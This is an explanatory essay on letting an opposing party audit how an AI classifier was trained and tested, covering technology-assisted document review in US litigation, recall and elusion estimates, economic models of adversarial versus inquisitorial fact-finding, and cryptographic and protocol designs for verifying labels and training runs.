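# Letting an opposing party audit how an AI system was trained and tested

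## What an opposing party audits, and before whom

An AI audit is a structured examination of how people built and tested an AI system and how the system behaves. Usually the developer conducts the audit or hires someone to do it. In some lawsuits and deals, the other side, which gains if it finds a fault, gets to examine the choices made in training and testing instead. Much of the practical experience with this comes from American civil litigation, where companies have used trained software since the early 2010s to decide which of their own documents the other side will see. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same arrangement in theory, and forms of it exist in finance and around the companies that build large AI models.

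Suppose a former employee sues a company for discrimination and asks for every email that bears on how it promotes people. The company has a million emails, and its lawyers label a few thousand, train a classifier on the labels, and let it pick which emails to hand over. Her lawyers never see the rest, so they ask who did the labelling, which emails they labelled, and how anyone knows the classifier did not skip the damaging ones. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a similar dispute in *Winfield v. City of New York*. Plaintiffs who accused a city housing programme of discrimination objected that the City had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed, but inspected the process in private and ordered the City to disclose more about the training.

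### Who examines and who decides

The company in this example is the audited side, and the employee's lawyers are the opposing auditor. A neutral evaluator, such as a court-appointed expert or a public institute, would do similar work with no stake in the result. The judge is whoever or whatever decides what the findings mean, which may be a court. The parties in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) agreed to take disputes about the software to a special master, an expert who handles part of a case for the court, with a right to ask the court for review. In theoretical work, the judge may be a simple program, or a person or language model evaluating a debate between two AI systems. The judge usually has less information about the system than either side does.

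Sometimes the likely opponent also decides, at least at first, whether the search method is acceptable. When two companies want to merge, the US Justice Department can send them a "second request" for documents, and it may later oppose the merger. The Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) requires a company to describe its search software in writing before using it, and to let the Department read samples of what the software rejected. The usual roles can also reverse, with the defendant auditing the plaintiffs. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes an order in the passenger assault litigation against Uber that let Uber audit how the plaintiffs' lawyers had judged their own clients' social media posts.

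*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) divides auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors work for the organisation, external auditors work under contract to it, and third-party auditors do neither. The employee's lawyers would count as third parties, along with regulators and journalists. This classification leaves out what the auditor hopes to find, which is what distinguishes an opposing audit.

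Red-teaming differs from an audit by an opposing party. Outsiders may attack the system very hard, but the developer invites them, sets their access and decides what to do with the results. The employee's lawyers, by contrast, answer to a client who wants a judge to see the worst finding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network as an example of outside researchers supporting a company's internal evaluation. The paper found that, at the start of 2024, developers did most evaluation of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively.

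### How the software picks documents

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party ask for anything relevant and not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. The producing party searches its own files and hands over the documents that fall within the request. Its lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry, but it need not be exhaustive. They may withhold work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a case.

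Reading every document is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kansas case in which 322,524 documents cost $791,700 to process from end to end, or about $2.45 each. At that price, a million emails would cost about $2.5 million.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) cuts out most of the reading. During collection, the first step, the company decides whose mailboxes to copy and over which dates, and removes duplicates. It may also filter the documents by keyword, in which case the excluded documents never reach the classifier. Lawyers then read a first batch, the seed set, and mark each document responsive or not. The federal magistrate judge in New York who approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012) pictured a senior partner or a small team doing this labelling, instead of the junior staff who do ordinary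 manual review.

The software fits a model to the labels and scores every other document by how closely it resembles the responsive ones. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, say 80%, above which a document counts as responsive, and decide when more training is no longer worth the money. Finally, lawyers validate the results by drawing a random sample, labelling it afresh and estimating how much the search missed.

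That is the older, one-time form, known as TAR 1.0. In more refined versions, the software selects the documents it is least certain about for labelling, and training continues until the model reaches a preset level of performance. The finished model then runs on the whole collection. An opponent checking the work can ask about a definite set of labelled documents.

Continuous learning, or TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. Lawyers label the documents the software ranks highest, the model updates, and the process repeats until few responsive documents appear. Practitioners compare this to microwaving popcorn, where you stop when the pops slow down. There may be no seed set to hand over, and the decision to stop matters much more because nobody reads the remaining documents.

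The newest form uses a large language model. Lawyers write instructions in ordinary English saying what makes a document responsive, try them on real documents, and revise them. Emory and Grossman, in *GenAI Prompts in eDiscovery* (2026), describe this refinement as central to the method. ComplexDiscovery's *Prompt privacy* (2026), in its account of their article, points out that the result looks more like TAR 1.0 again, because a fixed set of instructions takes the place of the seed set. The important difference for an auditor is that the producing party wrote only the instructions. A model developer had already done the underlying training for other purposes, and neither side is likely to know much about it.

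### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose that 50,000 of the million emails are responsive. The classifier marks 60,000 as responsive and is right about 40,000 of them.

- **Recall** is the share of all responsive documents that the search found: 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of documents marked responsive that really are: 40,000 out of 60,000, or about 67%.
- **The elusion rate** is the share of discarded documents that were in fact responsive: 10,000 out of 940,000, or about 1.1%.

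Raising recall tends to lower precision. A classifier that marked every email responsive would have perfect recall but would send the employee's lawyers many irrelevant emails. Guha and colleagues say parties commonly agree on a recall of 70 to 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, argue that no fixed figure should define when a search is finished.

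Elusion needs more care than the other two, because the discard pile is so big that a bad search can still score well. Here an elusion rate of about 1% goes with a search that missed one responsive email in five. In July 2026 the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a federal case in California, agreed to an expected maximum of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026; ESI is electronically stored information). In the example, a 3% rate would mean that 28,200 of the 940,000 discarded emails were responsive, and if the search found the same 40,000, recall would be only 59%. If just 2% of a collection were responsive, a search that found nothing would pass, so the ceiling means little without knowing how common responsive documents are.

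Nobody knows the true counts, so all three figures are estimated from samples. The Cerebras protocol calls for a sample of rejected documents large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at a 95% confidence level, which is about 2,400 documents by the standard formula. In the example, lawyers reading that sample would expect to find about 25 responsive emails. If the 40,000 correct finds are taken as known, that result would put recall somewhere between 74% and 87%.

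Biased labelling can undermine a recall estimate more seriously than sampling error. A document counts as "responsive" because a lawyer labelled it so, and that lawyer often works for the producing party. If the people who labelled the seed set read the request too narrowly and then label the validation sample the same way, the recall estimate will be high even though responsive documents are still missing. An opposing auditor can catch this if she reads the sample herself, but not if she receives only the percentage.

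### What an auditor might ask to see

Two documents illustrate how much an opponent can see of the choices made at every stage of the process. One is the Cerebras protocol, which the parties negotiated. The other is a template that the Department of Justice offers to companies that want to use predictive coding (an older name for TAR) to answer a second request. The Department stresses that the law does not necessarily require the template's terms.

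| Choice | Cerebras protocol, per eDiscovery Today | Department of Justice template |
|---|---|---|
| What to leave out beforehand | Disclose any culling by keyword, date, custodian or duplication | No keyword or manual culling before the classifier runs |
| Files that software reads badly | List the excluded types and say how people will review them | Manual review of documents with too little text |
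| How to teach the system | Disclose the model, its version, where it runs, and every prompt | Name the software and the lawyers who will train it |
| What happens along the way | Show any change to a prompt within three business days | Report counts of responsive, non-responsive and uncategorised documents after each round |
| How to check the result | Sample the rejected documents; elusion of no more than 3% expected | The agency picks one or two of five random samples of rejected documents and reads them |

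For AI systems in general, Casper and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can feed the system inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. White-box access gives the auditor everything inside the system, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train the model further to see whether hidden abilities surface. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, settings, documentation and the developer's own test results. It is separate from the other levels because an auditor can hold all of these records and still be unable to run the system.

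A requesting party in a lawsuit starts with less than black-box access. She cannot test the classifier on emails of her own, and she sees only the documents it accepted. A random sample of the rejected documents gives her part of what black-box access would have. In its template, the Justice Department also asks for relevance scores where they exist, but it mostly asks for records and does not ask for the model's internals.

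Cen and Alur hold that a meaningful audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the trained model. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so a flaw in the training records only suggests a fault, whereas a bad output is evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues point to weaknesses in testing outputs. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, and outputs do little to show where a fault came from.

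These positions differ less than they seem to, since Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Their example is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, one of its training objectives gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which inadvertently promoted angry and misleading posts. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An earlier audit of the objective might have forced the company to justify it. Similarly, in document review, a missed email in the sample proves a failure, but the auditor needs the labels or the instructions to determine whether somebody caused it.

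The case against wide access is mostly about leaks. In response, Casper and colleagues propose remote access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal duties borrowed from financial auditing, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. An opposing auditor has a conflict of interest by definition, so those rules are not available and the other safeguards have to do more to prevent leaks.

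### How each side can game the audit

Either side can keep to the form of an audit and still defeat its purpose. The audited side can hide things or make itself look better than it is, and it doesn't need AI to do so. Guha and colleagues describe how families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims, who were suing the gun-maker Remington, complained that the company had promised relevant documents but delivered more than 18,000 random cartoons and thousands of pictures of people go-karting and riding dirt bikes. A slanted set of labels is harder for a judge to spot than irrelevant cartoons, and its effect can spread over millions of documents while a respectable recall figure gives everyone too much confidence.

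The auditor can exaggerate what she finds. Any real classifier misses something, so the 25 responsive emails in the validation sample would be there even if the company had been scrupulous, but a good advocate can present each as a sign of concealment. She can also run up costs by demanding detail until settling looks cheaper than answering. Defence lawyers make this complaint about TAR, while other critics call the technology opaque and open to abuse by the party running it, and both could be right.

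An opposing party can also use an audit to look for secrets. Emory and Grossman show how in a hypothetical fraud case against a healthcare staffing firm, which is summarised by ComplexDiscovery. The defence lawyers first give a model a search prompt that only restates the plaintiff's request. Testing shows that the search misses things, so they add what they have learned from interviewing witnesses, then their theory of how pressure on profit margins might point to billing fraud, then a description of an unrelated supplier's financial troubles so that the model will leave out emails about them. Each addition improves the search, but the final prompt would also reveal the defence's weak points to a plaintiff who obtained it to check the search.

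They predict that lawyers who expect to hand over their prompts will write vaguer ones, and that the requesting party will then receive a worse set of documents. That is plausible, but they have not measured it. The parties in Cerebras agreed to exchange every prompt anyway. eDiscovery Today seemed surprised and wondered why the parties had not treated the prompts as work product.

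## Economic models of opposing advocates and neutral investigators

Economists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether a judge learns more from two partisans or from one investigator with no stake in the result. They call a contest between partisans adversarial and a process the judge controls inquisitorial, after the court traditions of English-speaking and continental European countries. Their models cover courts and committees in general, not AI, but each model's conclusion follows from a few explicit assumptions, so one can ask whether those assumptions hold when a litigant audits a classifier.

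### What a judge can learn from silence

Sometimes a judge needs neither an opponent nor an investigator. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models an interested party that can hide what it knows but cannot forge evidence. Suppose a company has measured the recall of its document search. The figure is 60, 70, 80 or 90%, all equally likely, and the company can prove it for free. The company wants the judge to believe recall is high.

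If the company kept quiet whatever the figure, the judge would assume the average, 75%. A company with 80 or 90% would then do better by proving it. The judge knows this, so she now takes silence to mean 60 or 70% and assumes 65%. That gives a company with 70% a reason to prove its figure too. Only a company with 60% gains nothing by doing so, so the judge can infer from silence that the figure is 60%. Economists call this process unravelling.

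This reasoning works only if the judge knows that the company has a figure, knows which way the company would like to mislead her, and is willing to hold the company's silence against it. Milgrom and Roberts also consider an unsophisticated judge, who learns only what somebody tells her. An opponent is much more useful to this judge, because the opponent will readily report the 60% that the company withheld.

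Even so, competition between the parties is not always enough to correct the judge's mistakes. For every mistake the judge might make, somebody must both gain from correcting it and have the proof. A requesting party who has never seen the validation sample has a motive to correct mistakes but lacks the proof. If both sides used the same careless software vendor, both may stay silent about its carelessness.

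The company in this example already knows its recall. When measuring recall is expensive, a company may prefer not to find out, and the judge can then infer very little from its silence.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how to get someone to gather information. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate their model in a form that is easy to put numbers into.

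Suppose a court must decide whether to widen a company's document search, narrow it or leave it alone. The court would have reason to widen the search if it had discarded responsive documents, and to narrow it if it had produced many costly, irrelevant ones. Each problem exists with a probability of 50%, independently of the other. Investigating either problem costs $8,400 in effort and finds it 60% of the time if it exists, so each investigation has a 30% chance of success. Nobody can fake or hide a finding. The court widens or narrows the search if it hears evidence only for that change, and leaves the search alone if it hears evidence for both changes or neither.

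The crucial assumption is that pay can depend only on the court's decision, because outsiders can verify that decision but not how hard anyone looked or how good the evidence was. A lone investigator therefore earns a bonus when the court changes something. If she finds both problems, the findings cancel out and the court changes nothing, so she earns the same as if she had found nothing.

| What the lone investigator looks for | Chance that the court changes something | Expected gain after effort, $40,000 bonus | Expected gain after effort, $70,000 bonus |
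|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One problem | 30% | $3,600 | $12,600 |
| Both problems | 42% | $0 | $12,600 |

With a bonus of $40,000 she does one search and stops. There is a 21% chance that the first search would fail and a second would win her the bonus, and a 9% chance that the first would succeed and a second would lose it for her, so searching again raises her chance of a bonus by only 12 percentage points. If *x* is the chance that a search succeeds and *K* is its cost, she needs a bonus of at least *K*/[*x*(1−2*x*)], or $70,000, to do both searches. The court then expects to pay her $29,400 for work that costs her $16,800.

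If the court instead hires two advocates, it can pay one only if it widens the search and the other only if it narrows it. Each wins when she finds evidence for her side and her opponent does not, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of *K*/[*x*(1−*x*)], or $40,000, is enough to make each look for evidence. The court expects to pay $16,800 in total, which equals the cost of the work and is $12,600 less than it would pay a lone investigator. The advantage grows as the advocates become more likely to find evidence. Once each succeeds at least half the time, no bonus will persuade a lone investigator to look for both sides' evidence, because the second search no longer improves her chances of earning it.

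The advocates' advantage in this example depends largely on how the court can pay. If it could pay $28,000 for each piece of evidence, a single investigator would do both searches for an expected $16,800, and the advantage would disappear. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows pay to depend on the information that agents provide and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. A neutral evaluator who takes pride in her work might also search on both sides without a bonus for either. The model doesn't include such an evaluator, though laboratory experiments have since compared the two procedures with real people.

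In Beniers and colleagues' model, each advocate has two chances to search. If one advocate finds something in the first round and the other doesn't, the other can at best draw, so the court must also pay for draws to keep her searching. With the figures above, it must offer each advocate $49,000 for a draw and $98,000 for a win. Each then expects to earn $49,000 for about $14,300 worth of effort.

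Having the advocates search in turn reduces the overpayment, because the court can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found. If each advocate searches for only one round, the overpayment disappears, but the court gets less searching. If the court waits longer so that each still has two rounds, some overpayment remains, because the reward must be large enough to make a second round worthwhile even though it is less likely to succeed. In audits of document review, the parties mostly work in turn already, since the producing party trains and tests its classifier before the requesting party examines the work.

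### Using what the parties already know

Dewatripont and Tirole's model assumes that the advocates start out ignorant, but in a dispute over training choices, the company usually knows a good deal already and the other side knows little. Shin (1998, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*) found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator's own investigation leaves her as well informed, on average, as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

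In a simplified example, the company has a 90% chance of being able to prove whether its search was adequate, and the requesting party has a 30% chance. Each stays silent if the truth would hurt it. The judge initially thinks the search is as likely to be adequate as not. A neutral investigator with the average of the two parties' chances, 60%, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and would be wrong in half of those, an error rate of 20%.

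A judge who hears the parties can rule against the company when neither side proves anything. She is then wrong only if the search was adequate but the company could not show it, which happens 5% of the time. If she put the burden of proof on the requesting party instead, she would be wrong 35% of the time.

Unequal knowledge between the parties helps the judge, provided the judge knows which party is better informed. If each party had a 60% chance of knowing the facts, the judge would be wrong 20% of the time, no better than the investigator. In Shin's 1997 version of the paper, improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own does not.

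In the stripped-down example, though, the error rate would still be 5% if the requesting party took no part, because it results entirely from the burden of proof on the company. A sceptical judge facing the company alone could impose the same burden, much as in Milgrom and Roberts. This strengthens the case for making developers prove that their training was sound more than the case for letting opponents audit it.

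Parties who gather evidence can also choose which of it to show. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that sees only each side's most favourable evidence with an idealised neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. Suppose the true recall is 75%, and estimates from validation samples scatter around it with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Each side draws five samples and shows the court only the estimate that most favours its case. On average, the company reports about 79.7% and its opponent about 70.3%, so a court that averages the two figures arrives at 75% on average.

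The two biases cancel because both sides took the same number of samples. If the company can afford ten samples and its opponent only two, the midpoint rises to about 77%. Taking the midpoint also discards information. With five samples each and normally distributed errors, the court's estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.3 for a neutral investigator who averages all ten. But the parties offer better information, such as a former employee's knowledge of which managers wrote the damaging emails. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

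The parties may instead agree on the data and argue about what it means. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each side builds a model of the same evidence and the court chooses between them. The court's decisions favour the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling which model is more likely. A judge who cannot tell whether a recall calculation is sensible may therefore do worse with two skilled opposing experts than with one neutral expert.

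### Waste and exaggeration

The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversarial procedure was inherently wasteful. *Common law versus civil law* (2008), a post on the blog Club Troppo, quotes his complaint that much of the money comes from "someone who is attempting to mislead". If each side supplied 45% of the resources in a case and the court supplied 10%, 45% of the total would go towards getting the wrong answer. Under an inquisitorial system, the court would do most of the investigating, and the side in the wrong would supply a much smaller share.

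Economists have since modelled litigation as a contest in which each side can improve its chance of winning by spending more. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi 2002) uses this approach to compare the two systems. In the simplest such contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With $1 million at stake, each side spends $250,000 and still has a 50% chance, so together they spend half the amount at stake without either gaining an advantage.

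In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, Stephenson (2011) accepts that competition can make people do more research, but warns that it can also lead them to distort information, sabotage each other and duplicate work. He also warns that people may do less research when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. A neutral evaluator who knows that an opposing auditor will check her work might reasonably leave the tedious parts to the auditor.

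The strength of the waste objection depends on what the two sides are looking for. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the advocates don't duplicate each other's work, because each looks for different evidence, and neither can mislead the court, because evidence cannot be faked. In Tullock's model, litigants can both duplicate work and mislead the court. An audit in which the opponent draws a fresh sample from the discard pile is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's model, while one in which two experts re-analyse the same sample and disagree at length is closer to Tullock's.

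*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) considers accuracy and waste together. Two parties who know the true damages appear before a judge who knows only the likely range. Each party can pay a fixed cost to testify. In an adversarial procedure, the parties decide whether to do so. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge decides in advance whether to hear neither party, one or both, but she does not investigate the case herself. The comparison is therefore about who controls the flow of evidence.

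Suppose damages average $1 million with a standard deviation of $200,000, testifying costs $100,000, and, for now, the parties cannot lie. The plaintiff testifies if the true figure is at least $1.1 million, and the defendant testifies if it is $900,000 or less. In between, neither could gain enough to cover the cost, so both stay silent and the judge awards $1 million. One of them testifies in about 62% of cases, the ones where the judge would otherwise make her largest errors. An inquisitorial judge cannot be so selective, because she has to decide whether to hear testimony before she knows anything about the true figure.

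In their formula, the harm from a wrong award rises with the square of the error. With the figures above, the adversarial procedure is cheaper if society values the harm from a $100,000 error at between about $16,000 and $310,000. Outside that range the inquisitorial procedure is cheaper, with the judge hearing nobody if the harm is valued lower and always hearing one party if it is valued higher.

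Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, with larger exaggerations costing more. A party that testifies always exaggerates. The judge corrects for this and still reaches the true figure, but the money spent on exaggerating is wasted. When both parties have to testify, each exaggerates less because the judge gives each account less weight. In the adversarial procedure the parties never both testify, so this reduction doesn't occur. If exaggerating is expensive and appearing before the judge is cheap, the inquisitorial procedure is better however much society values accuracy, because the judge can order both parties to testify.

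A judge can correct for the parties' exaggeration only if she knows how they exaggerate. If she has never seen a validation report, she will probably struggle to judge how much to discount one. Examiners can also make it harder for the parties to plan their distortions by keeping some of their methods secret, which is partly why US bank regulators long withheld details of their stress-test models.

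In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico argues that evidence can be useful even if people can fake it, as long as it costs less to produce for someone who behaved well. For example, a company that kept dated records of every labelling decision can hand them over for almost nothing, while one that kept none would have to invent thousands of consistent entries. This difference in cost rewards good record-keeping even if the judge never works out exactly what happened. The paper also argues that evidence nobody can fake, even where it exists, is unlikely to be the best choice for the legal system.

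### When adding an opponent makes things worse

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the court sets the advocates' pay. In a real lawsuit the court takes the stakes as given, and this can change the result. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts with fixed stakes who decide how much to find out and then what to reveal. Under their assumptions, each expert investigates less when the others investigate more. The judge may even prefer one biased expert to a panel that also includes an expert with the opposite bias.

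The reason is a kind of free-riding. Suppose the company thinks a further test of its classifier would come out well. Even if it skips the test, it expects the other side's audit to move the judge some of the way towards the truth, which it believes favours it. The test is therefore worth less to the company than it would be without an opponent.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) applies similar reasoning to parties who already have their information. When disclosure is costly, adding a party makes the others disclose less, and the judge can end up worse off even if the parties' interests are opposed. The others disclose more when it is concealment that is costly. A company with bad news expects its opponent to reveal some of it anyway, so it gains less by hiding it.

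In document review, explaining how lawyers trained a classifier takes time and may expose their work product, while hiding a known fault risks punishment by the court. On this model, an opposing auditor improves disclosure more reliably if the court makes honest explanations less burdensome and concealment riskier. Letting the auditor in without changing either could backfire.

The parties' wealth is another difficulty. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always costs society less for a given level of justice. However, what each side can spend depends largely on its own wealth, so the level of justice may be badly wrong and very unequal. The inquisitorial procedure may therefore be the better choice despite its higher cost, because the state can choose how much to spend. In an AI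 case, a former employee suing a large company may have good reason to audit its classifier but be unable to pay an expert.

An opponent who finds a problem can also take money to keep it secret. Emons and Fluet assume that the parties cannot settle, and nobody in Beniers and colleagues' version of the advocates model can conceal evidence, but real litigants can do both. Suppose the employee's auditor discovers that the company's lawyers systematically labelled complaints about promotion as irrelevant. The finding would add $300,000 to what the employee expects to win at trial, but if it became public, other employees would bring claims worth $2 million. Both sides would be better off if the company paid her an extra $500,000 to settle confidentially.

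The judge then never rules on the search, and the other employees learn nothing. The company can pay the opposing party to keep a finding quiet, whereas the same payment to a neutral evaluator would be a bribe. The company will pay more when the finding matters more to people outside the case, so private audits may be least informative to the public in the cases that matter most to it.

### The conditions that favour opponents

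The models favour opponents under fairly specific conditions, and each result depends on an assumption that a real audit may not satisfy.

| Opponents do better when... | Assumption that yields the result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge takes evidence at face value | For any mistake, somebody gains from correcting it and can prove the truth | Milgrom and Roberts |
| The judge needs costly evidence on both sides | Pay depends only on the decision, and opposed findings cancel out | Dewatripont and Tirole |
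| One party is much better informed than the other | The judge knows which party it is and can put the burden of proof on it | Shin, as simplified above |
| The parties know better than an outsider where to look | Their inside knowledge outweighs the bias from showing only favourable evidence | Kobayashi and Froeb |
| Accuracy matters a moderate amount | The parties know the truth, exaggeration is not too costly, and they cannot settle | Emons and Fluet |
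| Society wants a given level of justice at the lowest cost | Both sides can afford to investigate properly | Demougin and Deffains |

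## Procedures that let an opponent check training data and training runs

When a company trains a classifier in private, it may be able to fake evidence, and the judge may not know how far to discount each side's account. Many economic models assume that one of these problems does not arise. Computer scientists have instead designed procedures that make lying unprofitable or easy to prove, so the judge has to take less on trust. The most relevant ones cover the labels on documents, the computation that turns labelled data into a model, and tests of the finished system.

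### Showing the opponent the borderline documents

The former employee's lawyers want every responsive email, and the company wants to keep the rest private. If the lawyers read all million emails, they could be sure they had missed nothing, but the company would have no privacy. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) proposes a compromise, the critical points protocol, which shows the lawyers the responsive documents and as few others as possible.

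The protocol treats each document as a point in space and assumes that a straight boundary separates the responsive documents from the others. In the simplest case, each document has a single score and everything above some cut-off is responsive, though nobody knows the cut-off in advance. The steps are:

1. The company gives all its documents to a trusted third party and says which ones are responsive.
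2. The third party provisionally treats the rest as non-responsive and looks for critical documents among them. A document is critical if it could be responsive without contradicting any of the other labels.
3. The third party shows the employee's lawyers the critical documents and the ones the company called responsive, and the lawyers label them.
4. If the two sides disagree about a label, the court decides.
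5. The third party releases every other document that could still be responsive, given the labels settled so far.

If no cut-off fits the company's labels at step 2, the third party simply releases everything.

In an example with ten documents scored 1 to 10, documents 7 to 10 are responsive. An honest company reports those four as responsive. Document 6 is critical because a cut-off just below it would fit all the other labels. Document 5 is not critical, since any cut-off that included it would also include 6. The lawyers therefore see documents 6 to 10 and agree that 6 is not responsive. The cut-off must then lie between 6 and 7, so documents 1 to 5 stay private.

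Now suppose the company hides document 7 and reports only 8, 9 and 10. Document 7 becomes the critical one, so the third party shows it to the lawyers. They call it responsive and the court agrees. There are now four confirmed responsive documents but no confirmed irrelevant one, so the cut-off could be anywhere below 7 and the third party has to release all ten. The company has failed to hide document 7 and has exposed six irrelevant documents instead of one.

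The company gains nothing from other lies either. If it hides document 8 but reports 7, 9 and 10, no cut-off is consistent with the report, and the lawyers get every document. If it falsely adds document 6 to its report, document 5 becomes critical, and the lawyers see six documents instead of five.

Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the protocol has four properties:

- **Correct:** the lawyers receive every responsive document, whatever the company reports.
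- **Minimal:** when the company is honest, no other correct protocol exposes fewer irrelevant documents.
- **Efficient:** a computer can do the calculations in a reasonable time.
- **Truthful:** the company cannot do better than to report the true labels.

The lawyers have to see document 6 because otherwise the protocol would run the same way whether or not it was responsive, and they could not be sure they had every responsive document. Lying backfires because a confirmed irrelevant document close to the boundary protects all the documents beyond it. A company that hides a responsive document puts it in the place of that irrelevant document and so loses the protection.

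The two sides can also run the protocol on a training sample instead of the whole collection. The employee's lawyers then train a classifier themselves on the labelled documents they have received, and the third party applies it to all one million emails. If the lawyers use a support vector machine, a standard method that puts the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest documents on either side, they get the same classifier that one honest party would have trained on all the labels.

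The protocol has two serious limits. First, a third party must hold all the documents. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan suggest an email provider or the court, and say that cryptography can often replace such a party. They consider it easier to make a company hand over everything than only what is relevant, because the company then has no discretion to abuse. The second limit is that the protocol will not reveal whether the company has left something out of the collection, such as a manager's mailbox.

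The second is that the boundary must separate the documents perfectly, because a single oddly scored email is enough to let a company benefit from lying. Suppose document 5 is responsive as well, although document 6 is not. If the company honestly reports 5 and 7 to 10, no cut-off fits, and the lawyers get all ten documents. If it leaves out document 5, only document 6 is critical, everyone agrees that it is irrelevant, and the lawyers never see document 5.

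### Allowing for documents that do not fit

*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of perfect separation. The software picks documents in batches of, say, 1,000, and the company labels each batch. The third party finds the cut-off that best fits the company's labels, and shows the lawyers every document that the company called responsive or that scores above the cut-off. It also sends them some of the remaining documents as spot checks. Documents just below the cut-off are always sent, and the chance of being sent falls steadily as the score drops. If a check finds a document that the court rules responsive, the lawyers see the whole batch. These spot checks are a more targeted version of the random samples that courts already use.

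This works less well for both sides when no cut-off cleanly separates responsive documents from irrelevant ones. Suppose 200 documents in a batch are responsive and 800 are not, and the best cut-off puts two on the wrong side. With the strictest setting and a 1% allowance for failure, the lawyers are guaranteed at least 198 of the 200, and an honest company can expect to expose about 120 irrelevant documents. If the best cut-off misplaces ten documents, the guarantee drops to 190 and the expected number of irrelevant documents exposed rises to about 310.

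Dong and colleagues tried the method on two document requests from a 2009 research exercise with 723,537 documents. They compared it with showing the opponent every document that people had labelled by hand. A strict version found as many responsive documents while exposing up to 50% fewer irrelevant ones. A looser version, in which the company reports only a cut-off, exposed up to 75% fewer but lowered recall by as much as 10%. For one request, only 2,154 documents were responsive and the test required 30,000 labels, so even a 75% reduction would still show the opponent nearly 7,000 irrelevant documents.

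All of these tests simulated an honest company, so they measure how much the method burdens such a company. The evidence that the method stops cheating comes from mathematical proofs, which cover one batch at a time, not the whole search.

### Finding the step where two training runs part

A company might misrepresent more than its labels. Suppose it discloses its training data, labels and settings, but the opponent suspects that the model it uses came from a different run, perhaps one that left out some of the documents. She can repeat the training herself. If she gets a different model, a judge has to decide whose run followed the disclosed procedure, and the judge may not have the computers to train a model.

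*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) solves a general version of this problem. Somebody with a weak computer gives the same task to several powerful but untrusted computers, and is sure to get the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

To apply the method to training, each side saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and whatever else is needed to continue training from that point. Each side sends the referee a hash of every checkpoint. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. A side therefore cannot later pass off a different checkpoint as the one it hashed.

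Take a run of 1,048,576 steps. The two sides agree about the starting point and disagree about the final model. The referee compares their hashes for step 524,288. If these match, there must be a disagreement in the second half, and if they differ, there must be one in the first half. The referee halves the disputed stretch again and again, and after 20 halvings a single step is left. Both sides start that step from the same checkpoint and finish it with different ones, so at least one of them is wrong. The referee recomputes the step to find out which. (Debate between AI systems narrows a dispute in a related way, but over arguments instead of calculations.)

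*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to neural networks, where the main obstacle is size. Hashing one checkpoint of a language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so hashing one after each of the 1,048,576 training steps would take about half a year. Each side might instead save 20 checkpoints and send all 20 hashes at once. Both then rerun only the disputed twentieth of the training, saving 20 more checkpoints. Five rounds are enough for the run in this example, and each side repeats only about 5% of its training.

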